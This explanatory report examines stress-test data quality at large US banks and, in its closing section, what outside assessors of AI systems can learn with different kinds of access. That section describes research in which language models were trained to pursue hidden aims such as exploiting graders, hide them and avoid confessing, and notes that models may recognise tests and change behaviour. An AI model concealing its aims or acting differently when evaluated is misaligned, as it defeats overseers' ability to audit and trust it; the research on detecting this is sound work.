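Some errors start in the bank's own systems. Banks keep loan records to bill customers and prepare accounts, and the Federal Reserve often asks for information those records don't contain. If a bank's financial systems don't record loan covenants, for example, someone has to find each loan agreement, read it and enter the information by hand.

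Mergers add to the problem. A bank that has bought three others may have its mortgages in four systems. If one system stores a house's value at origination and another overwrites it with each new appraisal, the same column of the monthly file will mix original and updated values, though each number will look normal on its own.

### Errors that start with the instructions

Even a bank with excellent systems has to work out what a field means. In its May 2026 notice, the Federal Reserve addressed several problems that banks had found in the forms. For example, it had mistakenly put two fields about credit default swaps on the draft counterparty form, with no instructions, and it removed them after a commenter asked what they were for.

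Banks also asked how a zero differs from a blank in the "workout type" field for mortgages, which covers plans agreed with struggling borrowers. The Board replied that banks should enter a zero in the month after a borrower completes a plan, and leave the field blank in later months or if the borrower never had a plan. A program that converts blanks to zeros would therefore report many borrowers who never had a plan as having just completed one.

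Sometimes the instructions and the Board's answers disagree. The home equity instructions say that a loan's unpaid balance should equal its book value in the bank's regulatory filings. The Board had told banks in an answer that it would delete that sentence, but it had not done so when it proposed its 2024 changes. A bank that read only the instructions might have reported a different balance from one that also read the answers.

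Banks can put such problems to the Board, which had answered 76 of the 89 outstanding questions by May 2026. It sent three back for clarification, and the banks withdrew the other ten or the Board dealt with them elsewhere. It then retired any remaining questions from before June 2024. These figures don't show how long a typical answer takes. Two commenters wanted faster answers, and the Board said it was committed to improving. Banks can now flag a question as urgent by email.

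A bank must report by its best understanding while it waits for an answer, so one that comes a year later may leave it with a dozen monthly files to correct. Other banks may have made the same mistake without asking. The Federal Reserve sends each answer directly to the bank that asked and regularly publishes summaries, most recently in July 2026, so for a while one bank can know the right reading when its competitors don't.

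This also happened during the 2024 consultation. The Board said that a proposed instruction on netting would settle an issue raised in an earlier question, but a commenter pointed out that nobody could check this because the Board had not published the question. The Board published the content in September 2024, after the comment period closed.

Late changes create further chances for error. New accounting rules for loan losses changed the reports starting in March 2024, but the draft forms the Board issued that June omitted those changes. A bank that rebuilt its systems from the drafts would have undone work it had just finished. The Federal Reserve (2025) also clarified how banks should report certain data for the 2025 test, more than a decade after they began filing.

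### Correct filings that mislead

A filing that follows the instructions can still distort the Federal Reserve's loss estimates. When a bank agrees to sell a business, accounting rules may let it classify the loans as "held for sale" before the sale closes. That category can determine which model the Federal Reserve applies, so two banks with the same loans could have different projected losses. In the 2025 test, staff adjusted the data to treat such loans alike.

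Hedges raise a similar difficulty, because the securities schedule was designed for traditional hedges and does not consistently capture a newer method in which a bank hedges a layer of a whole portfolio. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), staff made limited adjustments in both the 2025 and 2026 tests for these hedges, divestitures, unusual expenses and synthetic securitizations (deals in which a bank pays investors to take on some of the risk of its loans). The Federal Reserve (2026) also uses special data collections to decide whether such adjustments are needed. Banks could not have solved these problems by checking their data, because the standard form had no proper place for the information.

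### What each check can catch

Automated edit checks, the first control, test whether the values in a filing are possible and consistent with each other. The Ohio couple's mortgage record, for example, gives a loan of $400,000, a house value of $500,000 and a loan-to-value ratio of 0.80. If the bank entered the house value as $50,000, the ratio would no longer match. A check could also compare filings from different months, since a credit score recorded at origination should never change.

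But this kind of check can't detect that the couple's score of 740 should have been 704. Both are ordinary scores, and if the bank makes the same mistake every month, the history will be consistent too. Someone would have to go back to the loan application to find the error.

Excluding extreme values may also remove accurate data. The Federal Reserve leaves commercial property loans out of its model if the loan was more than 150% of the property's value at origination. Most such figures are probably mistakes, but if one is accurate, the rule excludes a loan that deserves particular attention.

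The next control compares the FR Y-14 with the public FR Y-9C. A reconciliation schedule helps explain legitimate differences. For example, the Board proposed adding a separate line to that schedule for loans on owner-occupied business premises that banks approve by automated score, because the two reports classify these loans differently.

This comparison is good at finding missing or duplicated balances. Under the 0.1% tolerance, a bank with $200 billion of loans would attract attention if its totals differed by more than $200 million. But the totals could still match exactly if half the credit scores were wrong, or if both reports drew on the same faulty system.

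When staff find a problem, they raise it with the bank and request a resubmission, a corrected filing that replaces the faulty one. The bank remains responsible for the accuracy of its data. A commenter on the Federal Reserve's draft stress testing policy asked the Board to share information about data deficiencies with banks. The Board replied in 2019 that it would keep telling banks about deficiencies and letting them make corrections. This is an exception to its usual policy of only telling a bank things about its stress test that it also makes public.

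Staff and banks have little time to find and fix errors, because the year-end data arrive in February and the Board publishes the results by the end of June. The proposed move to September data would give them about three more months. The Board proposed the move for another reason, but the extra time may be one of its more useful effects.

There appears to be no public figure for how many FR Y-14 filings banks resubmit. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, since frequent resubmissions could reflect either poor data or careful checking. It would be more informative to know how much the corrections changed each bank's estimated losses. Errors would undermine the test if correcting them typically moved a bank's capital ratio by 0.5 percentage points, but would only be a nuisance if the change was 0.01 points.

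### Attestation

The chief financial officers of eight of the 35 banks must also sign an attestation. The Board adopted this requirement in January 2016 for the largest and most complex banks, starting with data for 31 December of that year. The officer attests that the filings follow the instructions, that the data on the bank's actual positions are materially correct to the best of the officer's knowledge, and that the bank has effective controls over them. The officer also agrees to report material errors promptly.

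The signature is meant to make a senior person care about a task otherwise left to the reporting department. An officer who has to sign will probably want assurances from the people who run each system, and the official estimate of 2,560 hours a year per bank shows that the process involves more than a signature. But the word "materially" leaves room for many small errors. The Board has published no comparison of data quality before and after 2016, or between banks that attest and those that don't.

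The other 27 banks file without an attestation, although the same kind of data determines their capital buffers. Their data aren't necessarily better, but these banks are generally smaller and simpler, so errors in their filings pose less danger to the financial system.

### Substitute loss rates

If the data are still deficient after a resubmission, staff have to estimate the losses some other way. The Federal Reserve described its rules for this in November 2025, and they distinguish between data that a bank didn't have to file and data that it failed to file properly:

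| Situation | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Portfolio below the materiality threshold, no detailed data filed | Median loss rate of banks with material portfolios |
| Loan data too poor to model the portfolio | A high loss rate, such as the 90th percentile of other banks' rates |
| Revenue data too poor to model | A low revenue rate, such as the 10th percentile |
| One field missing or wrong, but the model still works | A conservative value for that field, such as the 10th or 90th percentile of all reported data |

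The percentiles are examples, so staff have some discretion. Before they apply a high loss rate or a low revenue rate to a whole portfolio, they check with the bank whether it can still fix the problem.

Suppose a bank has a $10 billion portfolio on which the Federal Reserve's model would project a 5% loss, or $500 million. The bank's data are unusable, so staff apply the 90th percentile loss rate of 9%, and the projected loss rises to $900 million. If the bank has $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, the extra $400 million lowers its capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points before tax, or about 0.16 after tax at 21%.

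The extra $400 million of capital still belongs to the bank's shareholders, so the bank doesn't lose it. If equity costs 1 percentage point a year more than debt, the penalty costs about $4 million a year. That is two and a half times the average official cost of filing the FR Y-14, so it is worth correcting a few bad fields to avoid the penalty. But the penalty may not justify replacing an old loan system, which could cost far more.

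The penalty would be zero for some banks. If a bank's projected fall in capital and planned dividends add up to 1.9%, its buffer is set at the 2.5% floor. Adding 0.2 points brings the sum to 2.1%, so the buffer stays at 2.5%. From 2028, two-year averaging will also spread the effect, so one bad filing would add 0.1 points to the buffer in each of two years instead of 0.2 points in one.

### When silence pays

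Most banks would get a lower loss rate from their own records than from the high substitute, but for a bank with unusually bad loans, the incentive runs the other way. Here is the same $10 billion portfolio with different loss rates:

| Projected loss with good data | Projected loss at the 9% substitute | Effect of unusable data |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (5%) | $900 million | $400 million more |
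| $900 million (9%) | $900 million | None |
| $1.2 billion (12%) | $900 million | $300 million less |

The bank in the last row gains by keeping poor records. Few banks can be in that position for any one portfolio, but those few have the loans the supervisor most needs to see. Doing this on purpose would be a considerable risk for a bank. Staff would ask for a corrected filing first, examiners could visit, and at the largest banks an officer would have to sign for the data. Staff could choose a rate above the 90th percentile if they suspected the loans were worse. There is no public evidence that any bank has tried it.

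More banks have an incentive to leave single fields blank. Suppose the 10th percentile of reported credit scores is 640 and a borrower has a score of 580. If the bank leaves the score blank, the model uses 640 instead. Nearly every bank has some borrowers in the worst tenth and could gain by leaving their scores blank. Staff could look for this by checking whether loans with missing scores default more often than the substitute value implies.

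Substituting conservative values for missing data also penalizes a blank more than a plausible guess. If a bank doesn't know a borrower's credit score and leaves the field blank, the Federal Reserve assigns a conservative value, but if the bank enters 700, an edit check is unlikely to flag it. Because the substitution penalizes only errors that staff can see, attestation and examinations are needed to discourage the rest.

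A bank can openly choose the better result for a small portfolio, because it may file the detailed schedule even when the portfolio is below the materiality threshold. Suppose one of the largest banks has a $4 billion portfolio that would receive the median loss rate of 5% if the bank didn't file, for a projected loss of $200 million. If the bank expects the model to give its own loans a rate of 3%, it can file the data and cut the projected loss to $120 million. If it expects a rate of 8%, which would raise the projected loss to $320 million, it can file nothing and keep the $200 million figure.

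Now that the Federal Reserve has published its equations, a bank can make this comparison before it decides whether to file. If the banks with safe loans file and those with risky loans don't, the median will be too low for the banks that receive it. The Federal Reserve defends the median as simple and consistent, and using it spares banks the work of filing full records on every small portfolio. Staff could remove much of the advantage of not filing by using a rate somewhat above the median, but this would also penalize banks whose only reason for not filing is the expense.

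### What regulators have done about bad data

The best-known reporting error in the history of the stress test was in a bank's capital figures, not its loan files. On 28 April 2014, the Federal Reserve announced that Bank of America had misreported data used in its capital ratios and in that year's stress test. When the bank bought Merrill Lynch in 2009, it took on a large set of structured notes, a type of debt that Merrill had issued. As the notes matured, the bank failed to subtract certain losses on them from its regulatory capital, which by 2014 was overstated by about $4 billion.

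A month after clearing the bank's capital plan, the Federal Reserve told the bank to submit a new one and suspended the planned increase in payouts, which included a $4 billion share buyback. In August it allowed a higher dividend, but the new plan had no buyback. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies' financial reporting, fined the bank $7.65 million that September over its records and controls. The suspended buyback was worth more than 500 times as much as the fine, though that money stayed in the bank, which the shareholders own.

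The bank found the error itself after about five years. Comparing the stress test data with the public accounts would not have revealed it, because the public capital figures were wrong too.

Citigroup's case concerned data throughout the bank. In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main banking subsidiary $400 million over long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve issued its own order requiring improvements. In July 2024 both regulators found that Citigroup had not made enough progress, particularly on data quality. The Federal Reserve fined it $60.6 million, and the OCC fined it $75 million. The OCC also added requirements to its 2020 order. It withdrew those additions in December 2025 but left the original order in place.

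Neither regulator singled out the FR Y-14 when it announced these penalties, so the penalties aren't evidence that Citigroup's loan records were wrong. They do show how long it can take to repair a large bank's data, since Citigroup was still paying fines for the same kind of weakness nearly four years after the first orders. The OCC's $400 million fine was a much harsher penalty than $400 million of extra capital, because Citigroup's shareholders lost the full amount.

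In November 2019, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's UK operations £43.9 million for weak controls over their regulatory returns between 2014 and 2018. Those returns were British capital and liquidity reports rather than the FR Y-14.

The supervisor makes mistakes too. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced on 27 June that it had found modest errors in its 2024 loss projections for corporate loans and first mortgages, and it issued corrected results and capital requirements. The errors did not change the total fall in capital across the banks. But the corrections came a year after the original results, which the Federal Reserve had already used to set the banks' capital buffers.

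## How far the supervisor still relies on the banks' judgement

Even a filing with no errors contains some of the bank's opinions. If a company has drawn $25 million of its credit line, anyone with access to the account can confirm the figure. The grade the bank gives that company, however, is a judgement on which two careful bankers could disagree. The Federal Reserve puts both the figure and the grade into its own equations, so the calculation is independent, but most of the data still come from the bank.

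Each bank grades borrowers with its own rating system, so its modelling assumptions can enter the supervisor's model through the data. Banks' results are therefore less comparable than one would expect from a shared model.

### Facts, estimates and model outputs

The inputs differ in how much room they leave for the bank's judgement:

| Input | Type | What staff use it for | What could confirm it |
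|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn and committed balances | Fact | Exposure at default on credit lines | The contract and the account |
| Missed payments | Fact | Chance of default on mortgages | The payment history |
| Grade of a private company | Bank's estimate | Starting probability of default (PD) | Later defaults, across many companies |
| Reserve on a troubled loan | Bank's estimate | Loss given default (LGD) | The amount finally recovered |
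| Value of a commercial property | Bank's estimate | LGD | A sale |
| Trading sensitivities | Output of a bank model | Losses in the market shock | Trading results after prices move |
| Expected exposure to a trading partner | Output of a bank model | Losses on derivatives | An outside valuation of the contracts |

The mortgage model relies mostly on facts. The credit score comes from a bureau and the payment status from the account. The house value at origination is an estimate, though for a purchase it can be compared with the sale price.

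The corporate model gives the bank's opinion much more weight. For a private company, the bank supplies both the grade and, according to the Federal Reserve's model descriptions, the data that staff use to translate its grades to the common scale. The bank's own estimate of the company's probability of default is not among the model's key variables. Suppose a company owes $100 million, the loss given default is 40%, and its grade translates to a 1% probability of default a year. The expected loss is $400,000. If the bank gives a slightly better grade that translates to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $160,000, even though the company has not changed.

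The Federal Reserve's proposed corporate model would still start from the bank's grade. Because the model's categories would be broader, exaggerating a borrower's grade would make no difference unless it moved the borrower into the next category, in which case it would probably matter more than it does now.

For loans already in trouble, staff base the LGD on the bank's reserve. If the reserve on a $10 million loan implies an LGD of 40%, the projected loss is $4 million. If it implies 25%, the projected loss is $2.5 million. A bank gains much less by understating its overall allowance than by understating these reserves, because staff replace the allowance with their own figure.

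Even the definition of default depends partly on the bank's judgement. A corporate loan counts as in default if it is 90 days late or in non-accrual status. Non-accrual means that the bank has stopped counting unpaid interest as income, usually because it doubts that the borrower will repay in full. The model also sets the starting loss given default (LGD) partly by the line of business that made the loan, and banks report the line of business using their own department names.

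Banks' property valuations can have a large effect on LGD. Suppose a bank has lent $80 million against an office building worth $100 million but values the building at $120 million. After the 39% fall in the 2026 scenario, the building would be worth $61 million, but the figure based on the bank's valuation would be $73.2 million. Before any discount for a forced sale, the LGD would be about 24% using the true value and 8.5% using the bank's.

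The Federal Reserve depends less on banks' pricing systems to value their investment securities than to value their trading positions. Staff value a Treasury from its promised payments, and they revalue government-backed mortgage securities with an outside vendor's model. They could in principle value trading positions themselves too, but they would need details of every contract and a way to price the more exotic ones.

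### When a lower estimate saves capital

The best evidence on whether incentives bias these estimates comes from a different part of the capital rules. Some large banks use their own PDs and LGDs to calculate risk-weighted assets, so a bank that reports a lower PD can meet its requirement with less capital.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks in the same loan syndicate, a group that lends jointly to one borrower. Because these banks were assessing the same borrower, safer customers can't explain why some reported lower risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. This pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for fixed differences between banks, so some banks always being more optimistic than others doesn't fully explain it. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans.

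In the 2014 version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, the largest gap in average PD across a portfolio was 1 percentage point. A gap of that size could improve the typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

In the published version, Plosser and Santos add that low-capital banks' estimates explained loan interest rates less well, which they take as a sign that the estimates contain less information. A bank short of capital might also have a weaker risk department, but that alone wouldn't explain why it tends to underestimate risk.

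Comparing banks' estimates with each other can't show which bank is right. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested banks' estimates of default rates against actual defaults. They used loan-level data from Germany around the time it introduced capital rules based on banks' own models. The estimates banks used for regulatory purposes were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. With an error of that size, if a bank expected 10 of 1,000 borrowers to default, 15 to 20 would actually default.

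*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which uses the German credit register, finds that banks did not underestimate probabilities of default for loans that stayed under the traditional rules. Those estimates did not set the bank's capital requirement, so the bank had less reason to understate them. This makes a worse economy than expected a less convincing explanation for the low estimates on the other loans, though the two groups of loans may have differed in other ways.

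*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) gives some reason not to assume that every bank does this. The paper examines syndicated loans rated by at least two of nine large US banks. The banks' PDs and LGDs differed substantially, but only a few banks set PDs that were systematically high or low. If a bank is too optimistic about half its borrowers and too pessimistic about the rest, most of the error cancels out in the portfolio total, but an error of 0.2 percentage points in the same direction on every loan doesn't, however many loans the bank has.

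The two American results are compatible. A bank could understate the risk of its riskiest loans when its capital runs low without having unusually low PDs on average. Firestone and Rezende also had only nine banks, so they had little chance of detecting a pattern across banks.

None of this work tests the grades that banks file for the stress test. A better grade saves capital less directly there, because it only changes which category's average the staff apply, but banks still have an incentive to report better grades.

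### What banks know about their borrowers

The Federal Reserve would lose information if it ignored banks' opinions. Beyhaghi, Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *The Information Advantage of Banks*, studied the losses that banks expect on each corporate loan, as reported in their FR Y-14 filings. Changes in those expected losses predicted the borrowers' later stock returns, bond returns and earnings surprises. Banks also used the information when deciding where to lend.

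Haselmann (2024), who co-wrote the German study, gave the size of the effect when discussing an earlier version of *The Information Advantage of Banks*. After banks raised their expected losses on a company, its shares underperformed by 0.79 percentage points a quarter and its bonds by 0.20. It is striking that banks' confidential estimates contained information missing from the prices of securities that investors trade every day.

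The result comes from companies with traded shares or bonds, because the researchers needed returns to predict. But for listed companies, the Federal Reserve's corporate model starts from an outside measure instead of the bank's grade. The Federal Reserve therefore relies on the bank's opinion for private companies, where no share price can confirm it, and sets it aside where there is good evidence that it is informative.

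There is some evidence for private companies too. Claessens, Ongena and Wang (2023), in *If You Don't Know Me by Now*, used the Federal Reserve's supervisory data to measure how much private information a bank's rating of such a company contained and whether that information made the company look better or worse. These measures were related to the loans' terms and later performance.

But the quality of the ratings varies over time. In *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, Howes and Weitzner (2025) found that the quality of banks' information improved as local economic conditions worsened, especially for new loans, large loans and loans with high expected losses, and declined when local house prices were rising fast. This is a problem for stress tests, which are most useful during a boom and have to start from the grades banks give then.

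A rating can be informative and biased at once. Suppose a bank assigns PDs of 1%, 2% and 4% to three groups of companies whose true PDs are 2%, 4% and 8%. The bank has ranked the groups correctly but understated each PD by half. The Federal Reserve's use of category averages partly protects against this, because it keeps the bank's ranking and replaces its PDs. But if a bank's whole scale is one category too generous and the translation between scales doesn't correct for it, every company still gets a PD that is too low.

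### Ways to check a bank's opinion

Federal Reserve staff could use the researchers' method to compare banks that lend to the same company. They can also compare loans outside syndicates, because the corporate schedule identifies the borrower and a company's probability of default (PD) should be much the same whichever bank lends to it. If three banks put a company's PD near 2% and a fourth puts it at 0.5%, staff can ask the fourth to explain.

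The Federal Reserve already makes a comparison like this in one small part of the test. When staff pick the trading partner whose default would cost a bank most, they leave out foreign governments that banks rate AA− or better, using the median where banks' ratings differ. Staff previously used a fixed list of seven countries, so the change gave banks' ratings a new role. The change came after the Board agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's stress capital buffer on a consistent basis.

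One bank's generous grade can't move the median far, but if most banks are too generous, the median will be too. Companies that borrow from only one bank have no other bank's grade to compare, and they are often the smaller private companies that outsiders know least about. An outlier may also be right, since a bank that handles a company's daily payments might notice trouble first. If supervisors questioned every outlier, that bank could learn to keep its grades close to everyone else's.

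Outside data can replace some of the bank's estimates. Market-based PDs can be used for listed companies, but the findings on stock returns suggest that market prices don't reflect some of what banks know. Staff check corporate LGDs against Global Credit Data's pooled records. Pooling reduces the effect of any one bank's bias but can't remove an error that the banks share. For commercial property, staff update each value using price indices, so any exaggeration in the original valuation remains.

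Staff could also grade private companies themselves, using figures from the borrowers' accounts, but banks have often left the fields for those figures blank. Their grades would also miss things that don't appear in the accounts, such as the recent loss of a major customer.

Examiners can go to the bank, read the loan files and see whether a banker ignored a bad set of accounts or relied on an old valuation, which no comparison of numbers would show. However, they can read only a sample. If 1% of a bank's 10,000 corporate loans have indefensible grades and examiners read 200 files at random, they have about a 13% chance of finding none of them. Slightly optimistic grades on all 10,000 loans would be even harder to catch, because each would look defensible on its own.

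Examiners also use judgement, and it is hard to tell how much they add. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, explain that researchers can observe the ratings supervisors give banks and the actions they take, but not the raw information behind them. Those ratings and actions also reflect public information, and several regulators may supervise the same bank.

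Defaults can eventually show whether a bank's grades are accurate, but only across many loans. Suppose a bank assigns a PD of 1% to 1,000 companies whose true PD is 1.5%. It would expect 10 defaults in a year and typically see about 15. But even if 1% were correct, 15 or more companies would default in about 8% of years, so one year's count isn't strong evidence. Ten thousand companies would provide much stronger evidence if they defaulted independently. In practice, a weak economy hurts many companies at once, so staff would need to compare banks over the same period or wait for several years of data.

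The Federal Reserve uses the banks' grades for corporate borrowers to set capital requirements before defaults can show whether the grades were accurate. In good years, few companies default whatever their grades, so an optimistic bank can look accurate until a recession. Trading sensitivities are similarly hard to check. Staff could compare them with what the bank gained or lost after interest rates moved, but everyday moves are far smaller than the stress test's market shock and may not expose a pricing system that fails when moves are extreme.

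Banks can also delay when a default appears in the records, as weakly capitalized banks did after the pandemic by extending commercial property loans. The Federal Reserve's property model partly allows for this by counting a loan as in default if there was other evidence of weak credit quality when the bank last extended it. But much of that evidence also comes from the bank.

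## What outside assessors of AI systems can establish with each kind of access

Assessors of AI systems also get most of their evidence from the company they are checking, so what they can establish depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and alter the model. Grey-box access provides part of this, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model.

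The evidence an assessor might ask for has different uses and blind spots:

| Access | What an outsider can check | What the outsider can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the company's claims fit together and match its stated policies | Whether the claims are true |
| Black-box queries | How the model responds to the inputs tried | Rare failures, and behaviour that changes under test |
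| Fine-tuning (a little extra training) | Whether the model has abilities it didn't show | Whether it was hiding them |
| Weights and activations | What information the model carries internally, and which inputs make it fail | Whether the model acts on that information |
| Training data | Harmful or copied material, and likely causes of a behaviour | Effects that no single example reveals |
| Logs of use inside the company | What AI systems did at work, and whether anyone noticed | Anything nobody recorded |
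| Staff interviews | How people carry out the written procedures | What staff don't know or won't tell |

### Documents and queries

Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that companies rarely publish enough detail to show how they ran a test or whether they left out bad results. A reader might notice that a company's report on a new model contradicts its safety policy, but cannot check the figures in either.

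Documents also affect how assessors test the model. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that giving automated auditors extra material, such as a codebase or transcripts of the model at work, could change the scores they produced. Two assessors with access to the same model may therefore get different results if they have read different documents.

An assessor needs only one bad answer to show that a model can fail, but can't rule out failure by collecting good answers. If an assessor sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A model that then answers a billion requests could still give up to a million dangerous answers. The estimate also holds only if the test requests resemble the ones people really send.

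It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that results may not carry over if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't give to models yet, so a model can recognise the test from the task itself.

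Black-box access can mean access to only the public product, or to a version without its safety training, which gives a better idea of the worst the model could do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the time an assessor has as a separate part of access, along with information about the model. An assessor with a month can design new tests and rerun any that give suspicious results, while one with a few days will probably have to use existing tests.

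### Training data, logs and interviews

Training data can reveal problems that assessors have not yet thought to test the model for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets. But reading the data isn't always enough. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested AI auditors that could inspect the data used to fine-tune a model and also query the fine-tuned model. The auditors gave high risk scores to a dataset that planted a hidden trigger, but did worst on subliminal learning, in which harmless-looking data pass a trait from one model to another. They also gave high risk scores to a protein-science dataset, which they mistook for false medical information.

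With access to logs and staff, outside assessors can learn things about a company that they could not learn by querying its model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could use logs to check how much of the company's AI activity its monitoring covers, how often alerts are false and how quickly staff respond. They could also examine versions of the model from partway through training, which may show bad behaviour that leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. In interviews, they could ask engineers whether today's safety methods will still work in three, six or twelve months.

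Such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their systems. Evaluators may also need AI agents to read the logs, and those agents make mistakes. Incomplete logs are a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing records of computing power with the training runs a company has declared, since a large unexplained gap could point to a model that the auditors haven't seen.

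They link these kinds of evidence to four levels of assurance. After a few weeks with a query interface, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. After months with internal records, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release rules. The two highest levels, meant to catch most or all deliberate concealment, were not yet feasible in January 2026, when they wrote. They estimate, very roughly, that the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per audit, the next $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year.

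### Structured access

A company that hands over its model's weights has no sure way to get them back, so researchers have proposed several forms of controlled, or structured, access.

The simplest form is a controlled interface. The assessor asks for a calculation on the model's internals, or for a round of fine-tuning, and the company's computers return only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the interface lets the assessor run any process on the model but not copy the model. They also describe a version in which the assessor writes and debugs a test on a mock model, and the company then runs the test on the real one.

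It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. Suppose an interface reports the product of one weight and one activation. An assessor who knows that the activation was 2 and the product is 0.6 can work out that the weight is 0.3, and could reconstruct the model from enough such answers. Even next-word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design.

Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't look into, can let an assessor test a model without either side revealing confidential material to the other. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute. The enclave held Anthropic's model and the institute's biology questions, and it produced certificates showing that it had run only code both parties had approved. Anthropic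 could see the testing code but not the questions, and the institute never had the weights. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

Assessors need privacy too, because a company that knows their test questions can train its model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both current practice and the proposals for improving it have neglected assessors' privacy. The enclave trials so far have used only small models that weren't in commercial use, so they don't show that the method would work on the largest models.

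The low-technology alternative is a secure room at the company, where assessors can examine the model freely but can't take it away. This is more flexible than an interface, since nobody has to anticipate every test. But assessors have to travel, and they may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work.

### The 2024 argument for looking inside

In 2024, Casper and colleagues surveyed existing research and drew from it three main arguments for giving outside auditors white-box access. At the time, developers that invited outside auditors generally gave them little more than black-box access.

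White-box access helps assessors search for inputs that make a model fail. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, but with this access a program can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The program can then adjust an input step by step towards one that causes a failure, instead of guessing.

They also argued that fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

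Their most ambitious claim was that a model's internals could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example was a model that might tell conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. The logic is sound, but an assessor can only show that the classifiers tried so far have failed. Even if one succeeds, the model may still treat all users alike, because its activations can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

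### Searching for hidden aims

An auditing game tests these claims directly: researchers give a model a secret and see whether investigators can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, even by exploiting the grader's flaws, and to conceal this aim. Three of four human teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

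This shows that outsiders can find a concealed aim without being told what it is. But four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helps, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Later researchers mostly replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat it as often as needed without remembering earlier attempts.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. All the tools in this table are black-box except honesty steering:

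| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening words are already written, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to make the model more candid | 22.3% |

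White-box tools helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when researchers had implanted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker of two methods to train the model not to confess. With the stronger method, they lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Honesty steering did badly partly because the steered models often confessed to things they hadn't done, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

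The investigator detected one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can label. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 using the second-model version of prewritten openings, which needs no access to the model's internals.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a better one might use the white-box tools more effectively. In another case, the autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, a strong clue that the model being investigated cheated on coding tests. The investigator still asked generic coding questions and failed to identify the cheating.

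*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar ranking for models that kept simpler secrets, such as the user's gender. Prewritten openings like "My secret is:" led the auditor to the answer more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools did better than ordinary questioning but worse than the prewritten openings. In an earlier draft, the white-box tools had looked unrealistically good in the setting where the model hid a particular word. The researchers traced this to narrow training data, which had biased the model's activations towards the secret, and mixed in unrelated conversations to prevent it.

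These results required more access than most outsiders have. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users write the opening of the model's reply or have the model generate the user's next message. A company could allow both without revealing the model's weights, so assessors may gain more by asking for these options than for access to the model's internals.

### Predicting what a model will do

White-box tools can only add value if they reveal something that asking wouldn't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, put this into a formula:

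largest possible gain in accuracy = √(I / 2)

Here *I* is the information a tool adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the assessor has learned from the model's past answers and its own explanation. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy in predicting that decision by at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats information already in those answers and that explanation, *I* is zero and the tool cannot improve accuracy.

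The test used 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models output a true explanation of their rule, some a false one and some none. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

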